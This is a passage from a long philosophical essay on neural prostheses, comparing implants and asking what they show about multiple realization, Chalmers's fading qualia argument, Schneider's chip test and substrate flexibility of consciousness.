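| Cochlear implant | hair cells | yes, for speech in quiet | poor in noise and for melody | no | close for some users, muffled or metallic for others | months to years |
| Auditory brainstem implant | auditory nerve and some processing in the cochlear nucleus | speech by sound alone in a minority of adults | usually far below a cochlear implant | no | little evidence | months to years |
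| PRIMA retinal implant | photoreceptors | yes, for reading letters | slow, through a small magnified window | no | little evidence | probably some |
| Electrodes in the visual cortex | everything from eye to cortex | a few shapes and letters | very far | no | spots of light | none needed for traced letters |
| Balance implant | hair cells in the canals | part of the eye reflex, steadier walking | below normal, and mostly in one direction | partly | the world jumps less | under 30 minutes for the resting pulses |
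| Touch through the cortex | touch receptors and their pathway | faster grasping with a robotic arm | far | partly, with biomimetic patterns | biomimetic patterns feel more like real touch | little seen |
| Brain–spine interface | a broken connection | yes, for walking | needs crutches | no | control felt natural to one man | enough to walk with the device off |
| Hippocampal device in drugged rats | part of the step from CA3 to CA1 | yes, for choosing a lever | restored on that one task | roughly | unknown | unclear |
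| Electronic neuron in a lobster circuit | one pacemaker neuron | the rhythm returns | regular bursts | bursts yes, chemistry no | none to test | little time for any |
| Cerebellar chip | a circuit that times blinks | yes, under anaesthesia | blinks late or unreliable | no | none to test | the chip did the learning |

Of the devices in the table, the cochlear implant and the brain–spine interface have the strongest evidence that they work, but the devices that most closely replicate the original signal, in the hippocampus and the lobster, have passed only very simple tests.

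### Craver's argument

In 2010, the philosopher Carl Craver argued that a successful prosthesis proves only that the brain has mechanisms a device can use. He distinguished three ways in which a device can match the part it replaces:

- It has affordance validity if it can take the part's place in a larger system.
- It has phenomenal validity if it turns inputs into outputs in a relevantly similar way.
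- It has mechanistic validity if its own parts, activities and organisation are relevantly similar.

A prosthesis can do the job of the part it replaces while using very different inputs. Carmena and colleagues (2003) trained monkeys to control a robotic arm with their brain activity. The neurons that controlled it were spread over several frontal and parietal areas, and were not the ones that directly drive a monkey's own arm.

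A prosthesis can reproduce the outputs of the part it replaces (phenomenal validity) without working the same way (mechanistic validity), because very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Chirimuuta (2013), in *Extending, Changing, and Explaining the Brain*, quotes Craver's comparison with heart and lung machines, which don't work like hearts and lungs. Craver called this "a blessing for engineers" and a mild curse for basic researchers. Engineers can build a useful prosthesis without understanding the part it replaces, so their success is weak evidence that anyone understands that part.

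By these definitions, a cochlear implant has affordance validity for speech in a quiet room. Whether it has phenomenal validity depends on how detailed the comparison with a healthy cochlea should be, which the phrase "relevantly similar" leaves open. The stretch of the nerve that fires most is roughly the same with an implant as with a healthy cochlea, but the timing of each fibre's firing is different. The electronic neuron matches its living counterpart more closely, since it fires in similar bursts, but it produces them with three equations instead of ion channels.

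Craver's logic is sound, but it doesn't rule out learning about a part from the prosthesis that replaces it. Datteri (2016), in *The Epistemic Value of Brain–Machine Systems for the Study of the Brain*, points out that a match in behaviour keeps a hypothesis viable, while a mismatch can eliminate it. His example is a robot lobster that Grasso and colleagues built in 2000 to test a hypothesis about how lobsters track chemicals in water. They rejected the hypothesis because the robot consistently failed to behave like a lobster.

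Prostheses can be informative in the same way when they fail. A balance implant's constant pulses failed to restore the eye reflex, so the reflex evidently needs information about motion, not just activity in the nerve. Cochlear implants fail at melody, which suggests that the brain normally gets pitch from something the implant leaves out. (Failures are harder to interpret when the device may have another fault, as with the midbrain implants that missed their target.)

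### Why plasticity spoils the inference

Datteri (2009), in *Simulation experiments in bionics*, had earlier asked when a hybrid of living and artificial parts can reveal what the missing part did. He used an experiment by Zelenin and colleagues (2000) on the lamprey, an eel-like fish that keeps itself upright when turbulence rolls it over. The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers proposed a rule that linked the activity of certain neurons, called reticular neurons, to the animal's rolling movements.
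2. They fixed the lamprey to a motorised platform and blocked the pathway from those neurons through the spinal cord.
3. A computer read the neurons' activity and tilted the platform according to the rule.
4. The researchers tipped the animal off balance and watched whether it could right itself.

The lamprey with the prosthesis stabilised itself about as well as an intact one, so the researchers concluded that the natural pathway follows the proposed rule. They inferred that because the device works, it does what the lost part did. Datteri argues that this inference is safe only if the rest of the animal stays the same.

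Suppose the natural pathway turns the lamprey 2 degrees for every extra spike per second, while the device turns it only 1 degree. To correct a 20-degree tilt in one movement, the neurons normally add 10 spikes per second. With the device, that would correct only half the tilt. But if the neurons learn to add 20 spikes per second, the lamprey ends up upright, and the device looks like a perfect copy even though it is half as strong as the original.

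If the rest of the nervous system behaves the same way with the device as with the natural part, that is evidence that the device does what the part did. But if the rest of the nervous system has changed, good performance with the device may only mean that those other parts have learned to make up for its errors.

Datteri notes that Zelenin and colleagues tested the lamprey immediately after connecting the device, without any training, so the animal had little time to adapt. He knew of no other experiment that had used a prosthesis in this way to discover what the replaced part does. The lobster experiment follows a similar logic, though, and also left little time for learning.

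Besides ruling out plasticity, a test has to be one that a bad copy would fail. The lobster's rhythm was a weak test of this, since it returned even when the electronic neuron fired irregularly on its own. A short test also can't show whether an artificial part would join in slow adjustments like those that Prinz and Marder saw.

### Chirimuuta's reply

Most neural prostheses work only because the brain adapts to them, so few could meet Datteri's condition. Chirimuuta objects that many ordinary experiments couldn't meet it either. In a typical vision experiment, people practise judging the contrast of striped patterns until they stop improving, and this kind of practice changes the visual cortex. If we can't learn about an unchanged brain by studying a changed one, then much of neuroscience has the same problem.

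Chirimuuta also thinks Craver and Datteri take too narrow a view of what neuroscientists want to know. They assume the aim is to describe a particular circuit, but researchers often want a general principle that holds across many circuits. She therefore adds "organisational validity" to Craver's list. A model has organisational validity if it captures rules of coding and organisation that stay the same when individual neurons change their roles.

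Her main example is the monkey experiment by Carmena and colleagues. The monkeys first moved a cursor with a hand-held pole, while the researchers fitted a model that predicted hand position, speed and grip from brain activity. The researchers then disconnected the pole and let the model's predictions control the cursor, sometimes through a robotic arm. Performance dropped at once but improved with practice, and the monkeys soon stopped moving their own arms.

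Many neurons in the motor cortex fire most for movement in one direction. Neuroscientists disagreed about whether this tuning reflects the movement of the arm or a more abstract goal, such as getting the cursor to a target. In the experiment, tuning weakened when the researchers disconnected the pole, even though the monkeys were still moving it. It weakened again when the monkeys stopped moving their arms, then grew stronger as they got better at the task, but it never regained its original strength. Carmena and colleagues concluded that both views are partly right.

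The early drop is weak evidence for this, because the researchers measured tuning against the cursor's movement, and the arm no longer controlled the cursor. The later recovery is more persuasive, since by then the monkeys' arms were still and they had only the sight of the cursor to guide them. Chirimuuta's point doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is correct. The researchers addressed a question about the natural brain by measuring the very changes that Datteri wanted to exclude.

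Datteri answers that his condition never applied to such experiments. Researchers used the lamprey experiment to study the pathway that the device replaced, and the monkey experiment to study the cortex connected to the device. Only the lamprey inference requires the rest of the nervous system to stay the same. His distinction seems right, and it leaves less disagreement than either philosopher's first paper suggests. Datteri accepts that prostheses can reveal organisational principles, and Chirimuuta accepts two of his other conditions: that the implant mustn't disturb the system in uncontrolled ways, and that the hybrid must follow the same rules as the natural system.

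However, replacement contributed less to some of the principles Chirimuuta cites than it seems. One is that no single neuron is enough to control a movement. She cites a finding that accurate control of a robotic limb takes about 50 neurons, although other groups have managed with fewer. In the monkey experiment, predicting all the measures of movement took 33 to 56 cells in the primary motor cortex. In a neighbouring area, 16 to 19 cells were enough for hand position and speed, but not for grip. Datteri points out that these figures come from the stage when the monkeys were still using the pole and the electrodes were only recording, before the device had replaced anything.

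We can learn a great deal about the auditory brain, but little about hair cells, by studying how people adapt to a cochlear implant over years. Even what we learn about the brain depends on Chirimuuta's assumption that it keeps following the same principles as it adapts. She defends this for the monkeys on the grounds that the changes resemble those in ordinary skill learning. The assumption is less secure for a child born deaf, whose auditory pathway develops around the implant's signal from the start.

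### Seeing through the skin and the ears

Sensory substitution relies even more on adaptation, because it sends information through a different sense. In work that Paul Bach-y-Rita described in 1972, blind people received a camera's image as touch on the skin. With extensive training, people can use such devices to regain part of what sight provides. The signal reaches the brain through the nerves of touch, so the device does not replace the retina's function of stimulating the optic nerve.

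Maimon and Hemmo (2022), in *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, describe the vOICe, a device that uses a computer to scan a camera's image and convert its pixels into tones, which the user hears through headphones. Trained users can recognise and locate objects. Some users who have been blind from birth or early childhood have scored better than the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness on tests of visual sharpness.

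A task can partly return when nothing has taken over the lost part's work. Without any device, some blind people can work out an object's position, shape, size and sometimes texture by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. The vOICe, which turns images into sound played through headphones, can convey tens of thousands of pixels, while the PRIMA retinal implant has 378. The vOICe sends nothing to the ganglion cells, so it clearly doesn't do what photoreceptors do, even though it would be the better replacement for the retina if detail were the only measure.

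It is much less clear whether the experience returns. Maimon and Hemmo think vOICe users' experience is quite similar to vision, citing the users' behaviour, reports and visual cortex activity. The reports deserve some weight, but the brain activity is weak evidence. Reading braille also activates the visual cortex in blind people, and in sighted people who have worn a blindfold for several days. In the sighted people, the effect disappears almost as soon as the blindfold comes off. This suggests that touch can use the visual cortex through existing connections, not that braille readers have visual experiences.

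### Whether prostheses are cases of multiple realization

A kind of mental state or function is multiply realized when it occurs in physically different systems. Hilary Putnam used this idea to argue against the view that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. If a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry while their brains are in different kinds of physical states, then hunger can't be identical to either kind. A working neural prosthesis looks like an engineered case of multiple realization.

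Critics think real cases of multiple realization are harder to find than most philosophers assume. Shapiro (2004) concluded that the phenomenon is much less obvious than its reputation suggests. Polger and Shapiro (2016) require that two systems do the same thing in different ways, and that the differences matter to how they do it. Ordinary variation between individuals doesn't count. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour, for example, aren't two realizations of a corkscrew, because colour doesn't affect how they pull a cork.

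Maimon and Hemmo set a stricter standard, which requires that the two systems share no relevant physical property. They argue that brain plasticity, in which different tissue appears to take over the same ability, doesn't meet it. After a stroke damages the language areas on the left side of the brain, for instance, the right side often becomes active during language tasks, but the connections on the right existed before the stroke, and the left side had been suppressing them. The recovered language is also limited, so the ability has changed along with the brain state. The best recoveries tend to occur when parts of the left side resume their old role.

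Their treatment of braille is less convincing. They argue that if reading braille gives blind people a visual experience, the same experience goes with the same brain activity, so this isn't multiple realization. If it gives them a different experience, they argue, the same brain activity goes with different experiences, which would mean the mental doesn't depend on the physical. But "activity in the visual cortex" is a very coarse description. Sight and touch could produce quite different patterns of firing there, and those patterns could account for the difference in experience.

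The critics' standards can be met. *Functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020) compares the physiology of early vision across species and argues that mechanisms that differ by the critics' own criteria have developed the same functional properties.

The cochlear implant meets Polger and Shapiro's requirements only for a modest function, which is turning the frequencies in a sound into activity at different places along the auditory nerve. Described broadly, electrodes and hair cells both do this, but they excite the nerve in very different ways, and the difference affects how the job gets done. This function isn't a mental state, though, and everything that turns the nerve's activity into an understood word is still biological. So two people who hear "boat", one through hair cells and one through electrodes, are not an example of one mental state in two materials.

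The electronic neuron is a better case, because it replaced a nerve cell. It paced the same circuit as the living neuron, but with a few electronic components instead of ion channels in a membrane. The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale have argued that apparent cases of multiple realization disappear when people describe the function and the mechanism at the same grain. At a fine grain, the two neurons do differ in function as well as mechanism, because the electronic one can't respond to dopamine or serotonin. But at the coarser grain of bursts, they have the same function and still differ physically. By Polger and Shapiro's standard, this is probably a real case of multiple realization, though of a cell's function rather than anything mental.

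Maimon and Hemmo could resist even that conclusion. They compare mental states to temperature. Two gas samples with differently arranged particles can have the same temperature because the particles have the same average energy. They also allow that, outside psychology, the shared physical property may lie in a system's surroundings. On this view, the property the two pacemakers share could be the rhythm they produce in the rest of the circuit. But any successful replacement affects its surroundings much as the original part did, so every working prosthesis for a non-mental function would meet this standard, and none could count against their position. The standard is therefore not much use for judging the electronic neuron.

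For mental states, they don't allow the shared property to lie in the surroundings, so a prosthesis could in principle provide a counterexample. The hippocampal device is the closest candidate, because the step from CA3 to CA1 contributes to memory. But if its pulses only gave the drugged rats a new cue to remember, the device was more like the vOICe than like the step it replaced.

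## From partial prostheses to the replacement of a whole brain

No prosthesis has replaced enough of anyone's brain to show whether a mental state would survive the change. Philosophers have instead imagined surgeons replacing all of a person's neurons with artificial parts, one at a time. According to the gradual replacement argument, the person would still be conscious at the end. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls one version of this argument perhaps the strongest for substrate independence, though he thinks it has serious gaps.

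### From Pylyshyn to Chalmers

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave an early version of this thought experiment in 1980, in reply to the philosopher John Searle, who held that running a computer program could never be enough for understanding. In a passage quoted by Cao (2022) in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing more and more of a person's brain cells, each programmed to turn inputs into outputs just as its cell had. The person would very probably go on talking as before. Pylyshyn suggested that if Searle were right, the words would at some point stop meaning anything to the speaker, and no listener could tell.

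Tom Cuda developed the neuron-by-neuron version in 1985. The best-known statement comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, and he expanded it a year later in his book *The Conscious Mind*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. An artificial part could respond to every input as a given neuron would.
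2. If every part did this, the person's behaviour would stay the same throughout, including everything they said about their experience.
3. If the fully replaced brain had no experience, then experience would either vanish suddenly at some step or fade away gradually.
4. It wouldn't vanish suddenly, because swapping one neuron for a perfect match is too small a change.
5. It wouldn't fade, because a rational, attentive person couldn't be so badly wrong about their own experience.
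6. So the fully replaced brain would have experience.

Chalmers illustrates this with a man called Dave, who is watching a loud, colourful basketball game. Robot, at the far end of the sequence, has chips in place of all Dave's neurons, and Joe, somewhere in the middle, has some of each. If Robot has no experience and nothing vanishes suddenly, Joe's experience must be fading. He might see pale pink where Dave sees bright red, and hear a distant rumble instead of a roaring crowd. But Joe's parts do the same things as Dave's, so he says the colours are dazzling and, in every way that affects what he does, believes it. Chalmers accepts that this is logically possible, but thinks we have no reason to believe that consciousness and judgement are so badly mismatched in the real world.

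The "dancing qualia" version is meant to show that the replaced brain would also have the same experiences as the original. Suppose Robot sees blue where Dave sees red. Then somewhere along the sequence there must be two brains that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers imagines installing both versions of the parts that differ in one head, with a switch between them. Each flick of the switch would change the person's experience from red to blue or back, but the person would notice nothing because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals either way. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case, though according to Mogensen he now thinks the fading version is the stronger argument.

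Chalmers concludes that if something has the same organisation as a conscious brain, at a fine enough grain, it has the same experiences. This conditional could be true even if only living neurons could have that organisation. To know whether a silicon brain would be conscious, we need to know both whether the conditional is true and whether silicon parts could match neurons.

### Searle's alternatives

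In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined doctors treating a failing brain by putting chips in the visual cortex, then adding more as the damage spread. He described three possible outcomes:

| Experience | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| stays the same | stays the same |
| shrinks and finally disappears | stays the same |
| stays the same | disappears, so the doctors think the patient is gone |

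The outcome that threatens Chalmers's conclusion is that experience shrinks while behaviour stays the same. Searle imagines a patient who realises that he is going blind but hears his own voice say, outside his control, that he sees a red object. This realisation is hard to accept, because the remaining neurons receive the same signals as before and so should do what they did before. The patient would have to have a new, horrified thought without any new activity in his brain. Chalmers's Joe, who doesn't notice anything, is a more coherent picture of fading.

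If a person became paralysed while their experience stayed intact, the chips would have failed to reproduce the neurons' outputs. This engineering failure would not show what would happen if the chips worked.

Real prostheses usually change both experience and behaviour, a result that isn't on Searle's list. A cochlear implant user may say that voices sound metallic, and will also mishear words in a noisy room. The implant sends the brain a different signal, so these changes are unsurprising. The philosophers' cases are puzzling because the signal stays the same.

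### How far existing devices have got

No surgeon has taken the first step on the path from Dave to Robot, which is to replace a single neuron in a person's brain with a part that matches it. Most neural prostheses exchange signals with a largely intact brain. An auditory brainstem implant stands in for a whole nerve, but it uses at most 21 electrodes in place of some 30,000 fibres, so no part of it corresponds to any one neuron.

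The lobster experiment, in which an electronic neuron restored a circuit's rhythm, went further by replacing one of the circuit's 14 neurons. The same proportion of a human brain would be about six billion neurons.

The tissue that produces the report also matters. When a man says that a sentence sounds the same through his implant as through his normal ear, he has used living neurons to hear it, compare the sounds and speak. His report is therefore no evidence about whether an artificial part could have helped to produce the experience itself.

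### Whether an artificial part could match a neuron

Cao argues that a part that did everything a neuron does would probably have to be very similar to a neuron. She asks only whether anything else could have the brain's functional organisation, and takes no position on whether such a thing would be conscious. She could therefore accept Chalmers's conditional and still deny that a silicon brain is possible.

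Neurons communicate in many ways besides spikes. Nitric oxide, for example, is a gas that passes through cell membranes and acts inside nearby cells without a synapse. Astrocytes, which are support cells, regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including the startle response. ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, also works as a signal between them. An artificial neuron would have to detect and release substances like these in the right places. It would also have to reproduce the changes in a neuron's internal state, because they affect how the neuron responds next time.

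Simulating the chemistry would also be difficult. Cao notes that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. Godfrey-Smith quotes the philosopher Ned Block, who says that chemicals that spread slowly through the fluid around neurons, and molecules that pass directly from one cell to the next, may be impossible to simulate "in real time in a small space".

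Thagard (2022) argues in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* that energy is another obstacle. The silicon circuit modelled on a respiratory neuron allows a rough estimate of the power needed. It used 139 billionths of a watt while firing 240 times a second, so 86 billion copies would use about 12,000 watts, while a human brain uses about 20. But most neurons fire far less often. If the power fell in proportion, a whole brain of these circuits firing once a second would need about 50 watts. Energy therefore doesn't look like a fatal problem for replicating spikes alone, but nobody knows how much more power it would take to replicate the chemistry as well.

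Cao is much less pessimistic about narrow tasks. She says she is agnostic, or even optimistic, about reproducing very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties of the neurons matter. The prostheses that have done a neuron's job have been similarly narrow, handling one rhythm or one well-timed blink, usually for a short time and often in a dish. Cao also warns that neurons in tissue slices tend to oscillate in ways that are rare in a living animal, which is another reason to be cautious about what a restored rhythm shows.

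Godfrey-Smith thinks that something besides spikes may matter for experience in particular. Brain waves, which electrodes can pick up from the scalp, come partly from movements of ions too weak to trigger a spike. In an experiment he describes, flies saw a large object and a small object flickering at different rates. Rhythms in a fly's brain usually matched the flicker of the large object, which flies prefer. When researchers used a reward circuit to make the small object more attractive, the rhythms matched its flicker instead. This ties brain rhythms to attention but doesn't show that they produce experience. If they do, matching a neuron's spikes won't be enough to preserve experience.

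### Whether a close match is good enough

Chalmers replies in *The Conscious Mind* that biological systems are noisy, so a neuron's response to an input falls somewhere within a range. A replacement only has to respond within the same range, because the neuron could have given that response itself.

Godfrey-Smith answers that this works only for one response at a time. Neurons change as they operate, so small differences build up and affect one another. Suppose a neuron fires 10 milliseconds after a certain input, give or take 1 millisecond, and its replacement averages 10.2 milliseconds with the same variation. Nobody could tell from a single spike which of the two had fired. Over 10,000 spikes, though, the random error in the average shrinks to about 0.01 milliseconds, a twentieth of the 0.2-millisecond extra delay. A synapse that strengthens or weakens according to the timing of spikes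 could end up in a different state.

This is a good answer to the reply as Chalmers gives it, but a better replacement could get around it. Suppose the part copies the neuron's average response, its variability and the way it changes with use. Its history will still diverge from the one the neuron would have had, but so would the neuron's own history if the noise had been different. Chalmers needs the replaced brain to develop in a way that the original could have, and small mismatches don't rule that out.

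Nobody has tested a device against this standard. The silicon circuit fitted to a hippocampal neuron comes closest, but we can't say whether its errors fell within the neuron's own noise.

### Why early success might not continue

Prostheses show that a nervous system can keep a capacity even when an artificial part is a poor match. But the most successful devices, especially the cochlear implant, depend on living tissue adapting to them, and each neuron that surgeons replace leaves less of that tissue. The success of partial prostheses therefore does not show that surgeons could replace a whole brain with parts that are only roughly right.

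If the artificial parts are crude and can't learn, the rest of the brain has to adjust to their errors. It can do this when the parts make up 5% of the brain, but at 95% there are far more errors and hardly any brain left to adjust to them. As parts are replaced, the person might do well for a long time and then get worse quickly. An imperfect part is therefore much less of a problem in a prosthesis than in a complete replacement, where the parts would also have to do the adapting. The chip that learned when to blink shows that an artificial part can learn something, though that chip had only one synapse.

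This also affects the argument about experience. Chalmers assumes that behaviour stays the same throughout the replacement, so Joe can't give any sign that something is wrong. With realistic parts, he might slur his words, forget things or complain that colours look dull. Godfrey-Smith concludes that there is no reason to expect experience to survive a slow replacement unchanged. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that experience would disappear, since people usually remain conscious when illness or old age changes how their brains function.

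### Whether the same function means the same experience

Block thinks even perfect replacements might not preserve experience, as he explained to the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast *Mindscape* in January 2026. He distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, the thing that does the causing. For example, gears and electrical switches can both play the role of adding two numbers. Block gives a 50% chance that consciousness depends on the role alone and a 50% chance that it needs a particular kind of realizer. He also discusses this question in his 2025 article "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?"

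He allows that neurons using different ions might do just as well if they worked by similar mechanisms, so he isn't tying consciousness to particular materials. In the case of an abacus, it might matter that it works by sliding beads instead of switching currents, but not whether its frame is iron or wood. One mechanism he suggests is the constant conversion of electrical signals into chemical ones and back. He mentions comb jellies, which he says had a purely electrical nervous system at one stage and never gave rise to more complex animals. He rightly calls this speculation, because even if electrical nervous systems are bad at producing complex animals, that is weak evidence that they can't produce experience.

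Cochlear implants remove one such conversion, between the hair cells and the nerve, and people still hear through them. But this doesn't count against Block's suggestion, because the implants leave every chemical synapse from the nerve inwards in place.

According to Godfrey-Smith, Block also objects more directly that the replacement argument begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether experience could change while behaviour stayed the same. Joe does seem to have something wrong with him, since his judgements about his own experience are wildly mistaken. Chalmers says that he doesn't, because his parts function as well as Dave's, but we can accept that only if we assume from the start that function is all that matters.

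According to SelfAwarePatterns (2025), in *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block acknowledges that what looks like a realizer at one level of detail may itself be computing something at a finer level. If a replacement had to copy how a neuron turns electrical signals into chemical ones, a sufficiently detailed description of the neuron's function would include that conversion. Part of Block's dispute with Chalmers may therefore be about how detailed the description has to be. They would still disagree about a replacement that matched a neuron's function in every detail but used a different mechanism.

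### Biological naturalism and integrated information theory

Biological naturalism is the view that the biology of nervous systems may be essential to having a mind. Godfrey-Smith (2026) credits the term, in roughly this sense, to Searle. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a strong form of the view, in which consciousness depends on intrinsic properties of the living material. One property he considers is autopoiesis, the way a living thing continually produces and repairs its own parts. No chip in any existing prosthesis does this, so on Seth's view the living brain would produce all of a prosthesis user's experience.

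Other biological naturalists make a weaker claim. IAI's *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation* explains that they can hold that what a system does depends on its physical make-up, so silicon couldn't do everything a brain does. They needn't hold that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in consciousness. A keynote speaker at ESPP (2026), a conference on philosophy and psychology, similarly argued that in living, conscious beings we can't separate the role from the realizer. People who hold this version can accept Chalmers's conditional, but they don't think anyone could build the robot.

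Integrated information theory, by contrast, implies that consciousness could fade. The theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with the way the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. In 2015, he and Christof Koch argued that an ordinary computer simulating a brain would have almost no consciousness, however accurate the simulation, because its transistors are connected in a much simpler way than neurons are, whatever program is running. If small computers of this kind gradually replaced the parts of a person's brain, the theory predicts that the person's consciousness would shrink even though they went on behaving normally.

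The theory allows artificial hardware to be conscious if its physical parts affect one another as neurons do, but it denies that matching inputs and outputs is enough. Whether this is a problem for Chalmers depends on how good the theory is, and the theory is very controversial. Someone who finds Joe's situation absurd could just as well treat the prediction as a reason to reject the theory.

### Mogensen's reply from vagueness and holism

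Mogensen tries to show that someone can deny that Robot is conscious without accepting that experience either fades or suddenly disappears. If people replace the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time, at some stage it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, because there is no precise rule for how much bronze a bronze needs. But the statue never becomes a bronze of someone else.

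Suppose Dave's experience of the basketball game is identical to a certain pattern of brain activity. As chips replace his neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that the pattern counts as brain activity. It is then indeterminate whether Joe is having Dave's vivid experience, but he definitely isn't having a duller one. So the replacement never produces a definitely conscious person who is wrong about what they are experiencing, and no single neuron's replacement definitely ends the experience.

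Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. On that view, one neuron would make the difference. Mogensen compares this to writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, in fainter and fainter pencil. The writing fades, but the socks it describes stay just as bright, until no sentence is left on the page. Similarly, whatever carries an experience might decay without the world looking any dimmer, until the experience was gone.

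The order of replacement creates a difficulty. If surgeons first replace all the neurons that deal with vision, it seems natural for a biological theorist to say that Joe has lost his sight and kept his hearing. But then Joe would be blind while insisting that he can see, which is the kind of mistake Mogensen wanted to avoid. This matters for prostheses because engineers work on one sense or region at a time, not on neurons picked at random.

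Mogensen responds to this problem by appealing to holism, the idea that parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. The silicon parts still add visual information to the overall pattern, so the question is whether that whole pattern counts as brain activity. Whether sight and hearing are conscious therefore becomes indeterminate for both together. A person blinded by a stroke differs because no visual information reaches the pattern, and what remains is clearly brain activity.

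In an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen (2024) said he was confident that consciousness has vague boundaries but kept changing his mind about holism. He also pointed out that rejecting holism may not be enough to defend Chalmers's argument. If visual experience arises separately at the back of the brain, as some neuroscientists think, the areas at the front that we use to judge what we experience might fail to register it, which would make Joe's mistake less strange.

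Mogensen's reply shows that a biological view of consciousness is coherent, but it also implies that someone could appear to be screaming in pain while there was no fact of the matter about whether they felt anything. Chalmers and many others find borderline consciousness hard to make sense of. But a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious beings is also hard to believe in, because evolution got from single cells to people through very small changes.

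The table sets out where these views disagree.

| View | Could an artificial part match a neuron? | Would experience survive if every part did? |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | closely enough, given the neuron's own noise | yes |
| Cao | probably not, unless it was very like a neuron | leaves this open |
| Godfrey-Smith | never exactly | thinks an exact match makes no sense |
| Block | assumes so for the sake of argument | might depend on the mechanism |
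| Integrated information theory | possibly | only if the hardware had the right physical structure |
| Mogensen | leaves this open | the argument doesn't establish it |

### Whether anyone could find out

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed an experiment often called the chip test. A chip replaces a part of your brain that contributes to conscious experience, while you pay attention to what you are experiencing. If you report that some of your experience has gone, and better chips of the same kind don't bring it back, then that kind of chip probably can't support consciousness. If you notice no change, that is evidence that it can.

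David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel objected in 2021 that the test can't persuade the people it is meant to persuade. Those people already doubt that a being with a silicon brain would be conscious, even if it sincerely said it was. So they have no reason to trust the same claim from someone whose brain is partly silicon, since the chip may be causing that person to make it.

Bayes' theorem makes the problem clear:

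odds after the report = odds before × P(report if conscious) / P(report if not)

If the chip perfectly matches the neurons, the patient will report no change whether or not any experience is missing. The probability of that report is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't change the odds that the patient's experience is intact. A report from a patient with an imperfect chip could be more informative. Suppose a patient whose experience was intact would report no change 90% of the time, and one who had lost some experience would do so 50% of the time. A report of no change would then multiply the odds that experience is intact by 1.8. But the 50% figure is a guess about whether lost experience would affect what people say, which is what the two sides disagree about.

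A report that something is missing is easier to accept but hard to interpret. It could mean that silicon can't support experience, or that this particular chip was sending the wrong signals. Engineers would suspect the signals first, and they would usually be right.

In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) makes a similar point about the person with the switch. If the signals reaching the front of the brain are identical in both switch positions, it isn't absurd to think that introspection would miss a real change in experience. Some real people are also badly wrong about what they can see. In Anton syndrome, damage to the visual cortex leaves people blind, but they insist that they can see. Chalmers can reply that, unlike Joe, these people have brain damage that affects their judgement. That reply leads back to Block's question about what counts as having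 something wrong with you.

No existing implant is a chip test. People with a cochlear implant in one ear and normal hearing in the other come closest to having Chalmers's switch, because they can hear a sentence first through electrodes and then through hair cells. They often notice a difference, but the two ears send different signals to the brain, so we can't infer what they would notice if the signals were the same. Two listeners heard no difference at all, but this isn't evidence for silicon consciousness either, because their implants only supply input to the auditory nerve.

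Electrodes in the visual cortex are better placed for Schneider's test, but they stimulate living cells and don't take over any cells' work. The hippocampal device did take over some of that work in drugged rats, but rats can't describe their experience. In the human trials, the patient's own hippocampus kept working throughout. To come closer to Schneider's test, an implant would have to replace part of the sensory cortex in someone who could talk. Udell and Schwitzgebel's objection would still apply to such an implant.

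The pitch that an implant user hears from an electrode can shift over several years, and the user may not remember how it first sounded. So people could plausibly fail to notice a slow change in their experience during a long series of operations. But that would be an ordinary failure of memory, whereas Joe is mistaken about what he is experiencing now. There is no clear case of an implant user making that mistake.

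### Substrate flexibility without neural replacement

Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, accept that the replacement argument fails. They agree with Cao, Block and Godfrey-Smith that we probably can't make a silicon part that does everything a neuron does. But they think this applies only to minds like ours. Something organised differently might have a different kind of consciousness, which wouldn't require parts that copy human neurons.

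They prefer to talk about substrate flexibility, the degree to which a property can occur in different materials. Cups are quite flexible in this sense, since people can make them from glass or clay, though not from air. Flexibility also depends on how precisely the property is specified. People could use many more materials to make a corkscrew than to make a corkscrew of one exact shape and weight. Similarly, consciousness in general could be flexible even if human consciousness is not.

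Their argument has three premises:

1. Over its whole history, the observable universe contains at least a thousand species with complex goals, communication and cooperation.
2. These species differ substantially in what they are made of.
3. Some of the species made of different things are conscious.

The figure of a thousand is deliberately low. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, so a thousand would be one such species per billion galaxies. Pober and Schwitzgebel cite a survey in which the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy.

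They turn to chemistry for examples of differences in material. Life on Earth builds its proteins from 20 amino acids, but the same elements allow about 10^54 other sets, and a non-exhaustive search found thousands that would work about as well. In clouds of sulphuric acid like those on Venus, silicon could play a much larger part in carbon-based molecules, though life with silicon instead of carbon as its molecular backbone is probably impossible. An intelligent species could have a chemistry quite unlike ours.

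The third premise rests on a version of the Copernican principle, the default assumption that we don't occupy a special place in the universe. Pober and Schwitzgebel say that if only 2% of these species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be among them. They suppose that at least 20% are, which makes 200 species. It would be odd if all 200 shared our chemistry, unless species with other chemistries also lacked some important ability.

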